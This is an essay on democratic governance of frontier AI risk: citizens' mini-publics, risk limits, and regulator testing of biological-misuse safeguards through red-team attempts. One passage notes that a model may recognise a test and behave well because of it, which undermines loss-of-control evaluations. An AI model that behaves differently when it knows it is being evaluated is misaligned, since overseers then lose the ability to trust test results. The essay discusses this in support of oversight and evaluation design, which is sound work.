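Suppose a government asks 150 citizens what chance it should accept that a new model leads to a biological attack killing at least a million people. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The citizens hear from virologists, intelligence officials, developers, and patients who hope the model will speed up research. They recommend a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for any one model, and want the developer to show with 95% confidence that its model meets the limit.

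The legislature can change both figures if it gives its reasons. It might compare them with limits in other industries. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The legislature adopts the citizens' figures but notices that the total risk would grow with the number of models. It therefore adds a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year for all models together, which allows ten models at the per-model limit.

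The regulator now has to turn the limit into something an evaluator can test. It uses a simple model:

annual risk = (serious attempts a year) × (chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt) × (added chance of success with the model's help)

Intelligence officials expect two serious attempts a year. Biologists estimate that the model's help would raise an attempt's chance of success by 1 in 500. To keep the annual risk below 1 in 100,000, the safeguards may fail at most once in 400 attempts:

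2 × (1/400) × (1/500) = 1/100,000

An independent evaluator then makes 1,200 separate attempts to get dangerous help from the model. If the safeguards failed once in every 400 attempts on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,200. Finding no failures would therefore meet the standard of 95% confidence.

The model never gives complete instructions, but it gives partial ones in three of 1,200 attempts. The developer says that partial instructions are useless to an attacker, so the model passes. The evaluator counts them as failures, and so can be 95% confident only that the safeguards fail less than about once in 155 attempts. The annual risk could therefore be as high as 1 in 39,000, about two and a half times the limit.

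A panel of scientists with security clearance and a few members of the original mini-public reviews the dispute, but it cannot change the limit. The scientists can judge how much work the partial instructions would have saved an attacker. If they remain unsure, the panel applies the rule that the developer must demonstrate safety, and counts the three cases as failures. The developer then improves the safeguards and applies again. The panel publishes its reasoning as far as security allows, so that future developers know how evaluators will count such answers.

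In this system the developer knows before the test which result would block the release. Mowshowitz could not tell what score would have changed Anthropic's decision about its biological threshold.

### When the evidence is too weak

Now suppose the evaluator had time for only 300 attempts and none got through. That result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. So the annual risk could be as high as 1 in 25,000, four times the limit, although it may well be far lower.

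If the developer must demonstrate safety, it cannot release the model to everyone yet. It can pay for more tests, or offer the model only to organisations it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos. If vetting keeps out nine in ten would-be attackers, the same 300 attempts are enough to show a risk below 1 in 250,000, and the restricted release can go ahead. If the regulator must instead demonstrate danger, the developer could release the model to everyone, and the less it tested, the less likely it would be to find a reason to stop.

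More test attempts can't correct a bad estimate elsewhere in the calculation. If the model's help raised an attack's chance of success by 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500, the safeguards could fail no more than once in 4,000 attempts, and the evaluator would need about 12,000 attempts without a failure to show this. Real attackers may also try things that no tester thought of.

Loss of control is even harder to test for, because a model may recognise a test and behave well because of it. No known test could show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 a year, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on any model for which that risk is in serious doubt. Many people might want such a ban. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes an advocacy group's June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show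 that people can control it.

But citizens should know when they are choosing a ban. Before the legislature votes, the regulator ought to go back to the mini-public and explain which limits anyone could currently show had been met. The members might keep their limit anyway, or they might ask instead for specified safeguards. They might also ask for a comparison of the available options (release, restricted release, delay) across many plausible futures, to find an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Planners use such comparisons for climate and disaster risks, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the method's suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

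### Two proposals for citizens' assemblies

Several writers proposed a larger role for citizens in 2026. Landemore proposed the most ambitious plan in August. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for choosing citizens by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore would still prefer a worldwide, in-person process, but there may not be time for one, so the new plan has three tiers of increasing depth.

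In the first tier, AI models would put the same questions to hundreds of millions of their users and, within months, draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never do, including where regions disagree. In the second tier, people from around the world would discuss and correct the draft online, in discussions facilitated by AI systems. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would form the third tier and lead up to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and suggests that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies.

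Landemore concedes that AI users may not represent humanity, that models have unusual values, and that a few companies would control the models. AI summaries of public comments may also obscure less common concerns. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern one immigrant neighbourhood. Software may fold those 200 into a general category or drop them.

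Landemore responds to the concern about representation by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and this plan is designed for people who may have only a few years. The statement would also be of limited use to a regulator, because a rule that AI must never help cause a pandemic does not specify how small the chance must be before a company may release a model.

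Xiyue proposes more narrowly that citizens should help set the bounds of emergency powers before anyone needs them, and should later review whether officials respected them. A mini-public might recommend, for example, that a named official can suspend a model for 72 hours on evidence of an attack in progress, that only a court can extend the suspension, and that hospitals keep their access if possible. California's agency has recommended an emergency shutdown power, so the state's legislators could use such advice soon. Nobody can foresee every emergency, so narrow bounds might prevent a necessary response, but bounds broad enough to avoid this would hardly restrain anyone. A legislature could allow officials to exceed the bounds if they report it within days and face a review.

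### Setting the pace among rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. It pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

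*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes giving the task to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. One objection is that a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Hendrix quotes President Trump's version: "whoever wins AI, wins." *Pacing the Frontier*, now backed by 1,386 employees, shares that worry.

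Landemore and Tang reply that the race is a "stag hunt", a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. They all prefer the stag, but each is tempted to leave for a hare because the others might leave first. Each hunter therefore needs assurance that the others will stay.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, a country should slow down when

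4*p* > 3

or when *p* is above 75%. Inspections that raise *p* from 60% to 90% would change its decision without any world government to force it.

The reply depends on those payoffs. If a country expects to gain 5 by racing while its rival slows down, racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Assurance then raises the expected payoff from racing, because a trusting rival is easier to beat. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". If a government believes this, it is in a stag hunt, but Trump's remark suggests that his government doesn't believe it.

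Landemore and Tang argue persuasively for a smaller point, that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who use the companies' own thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. An independent assembly might be a more credible judge of what pace is fair, but it would still depend on inspectors for the facts and on governments for enforcement. It would also need Chinese members who could speak without fear of their government, and an organiser could not guarantee that.

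### A legislature and an expert regulator

The main alternative does not involve assemblies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The evaluators could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of those four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Amodei added that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter control.

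*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. If that is right, a legal limit screens out dangerous models and also gives developers a reason to build safer ones.

This route has large advantages. Legislatures and regulators can compel a company to open its files, fine it and stop a release, powers that a citizens' assembly lacks unless a government grants them. Voters can remove the people in charge. Ministers, Parliament and an expert regulator set Britain's limits for industrial accidents without choosing anyone by lot. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also questions the emphasis on random selection and deliberation in research on AI and democracy, and recommends attention to enduring democratic publics instead.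 A union or campaign group can check every year whether the regulator has kept its word, whereas a mini-public disbands when its work is done.

But under the aviation model, someone still has to decide what "unacceptable" means, and Amodei gives no figure in the essay. If legislators don't choose one, the regulator's staff will, probably after talking mainly to developers. A mini-public could advise on that figure without replacing any other part of the plan. It would give legislators a better guide than polls, and some political cover for stating openly how large a chance of mass death they accept. The legislature could also do this alone, as in Britain. The case for adding citizens is strongest where people distrust the legislature, as many Americans do. Even so, the gain in acceptance would probably be modest, because people care more about the decision than about how it was made.

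### Speed and secrecy

France's climate convention took more than eight months to produce its proposals, longer than Anthropic took to get from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. A citizens' assembly that had to approve each model would always be late, but it would have more time if it instead set a limit on risk, stated in deaths and probabilities. Such a limit doesn't become outdated when a new model appears, as a capability threshold can, so citizens would need to revisit it only when the benefits or the alternatives change substantially.

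Governments can also recruit people efficiently. When Taiwan wanted advice on scammers' deepfake advertisements in 2024, it sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers. Tang recalls that 447 people then deliberated at tables of ten, where people had to convince the other nine before their idea went further. Discussion is harder to speed up. Weinberg warns that an organiser who rushes 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours may get a tidy report but will lose the slow reflection that makes deliberation useful. Legislatures can also be slow, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act.

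Secrecy limits what citizens can check. In the worked example, the expected number of attacks would come from secret intelligence, and a full account of the three partial answers might help an attacker. Citizens can say how much risk they would accept without seeing either, but they need to know how wide the experts' range is and who has checked it. Review panel members with security clearance could inspect the evidence and state publicly whether the published range is fair. This is weaker than open scrutiny, and a public that distrusts the intelligence services may not believe the panel. A regulator working without citizens would face the same problem.

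### Who controls the process

Whoever writes the question can influence the answer, even if they report the results truthfully. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre that had no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

Who controls the options matters just as much. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 representative Americans who would be briefed for three months, then serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing material. The council would not draft any constitutions itself, and AI companies would supply some of the candidates. The council might choose sensibly, but only from the options it was given.

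Chwalisz asks whether deliberation that a company commissions about itself can ever be real oversight. The safest answer is for companies not to organise it. A public body can pay for the process, and participants can call their own witnesses and reject the question put to them. Weinberg points out that public bodies often lack the staff to supervise the software they buy for these deliberations and waive their right to audit it, so a vendor could gain unintended influence.

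Companies can also capture the regulators that oversee them. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Companies find it harder to build relationships with citizens chosen by lot, because they can't know in advance whom to approach and can't offer most of them a later career in the industry. Companies can still lobby the legislature after the citizens have finished their work.

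### People in other countries

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If an AI catastrophe killed people in each country in proportion to its population, about 96% of the dead would be people who could not vote for Congress or be selected for an American mini-public.

A legislature could partly correct this by instructing the mini-public and the regulator to count foreign deaths equally with domestic ones. That would protect foreigners' interests without giving them any say. Organisers could also invite people from other countries as witnesses or members. Other governments could set their own conditions for models sold in their territory, but refusing to license a model would not keep out a virus engineered with its help elsewhere.

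Only a global body could give everyone a say, and its membership would be contentious. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population would include about 40 Americans and more than 170 people each from India and China. The countries with the leading developers would be unlikely to accept its rulings as binding. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two existing bodies, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement between countries. The citizens' track that Connected by Data supports would add ordinary people to those talks. It could help governments learn what people elsewhere are willing to risk, but it would not give those people a veto.

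### If the public chooses badly

A cautious public could choose a limit so strict that it leads to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the model in the worked example would save 12,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and the developer needs three months to improve the safeguards. About 3,000 people would die during the delay whom the model would have saved. The highest risk compatible with the test is 1 in 39,000 a year. At that risk, releasing the model at once would mean about 6 expected deaths over those three months if an attack killed a million people, and about 640 if it killed a hundred million. Anyone who counts only expected deaths should therefore favor immediate release.

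The citizens might have good reasons to disagree. They may think the promised benefits are less certain than the developer claims, or that a disaster on that scale would do damage a death toll doesn't capture. But they should see the calculation before they decide, and the legislature should be free to add an exception for restricted medical use.

There is little sign that most Americans want to ban the technology. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But these were quick answers to an advocacy group's questions, and respondents didn't have to specify a limit or accept a delay.

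The public could also choose too much risk. Americans put the chance of a serious AI disaster well below the experts' estimate, and people who want cheaper medicine or higher wages may accept a danger that falls largely on foreigners and future generations. A mini-public would at least hear the experts' estimates and reasons before recommending anything. The legislature could also set a maximum risk for any recommendation, such as Britain's limit on the risk to any one member of the public.

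Legislators should be able to overrule the citizens' recommendation if they publish their reasons. They should also review the limit at fixed intervals, using one report on the harm that models have caused and another on the benefits lost to delays. They can loosen a limit that has proved too strict, although that won't help patients who died during the delay, but they may not discover that a limit is too loose until a catastrophe happens.
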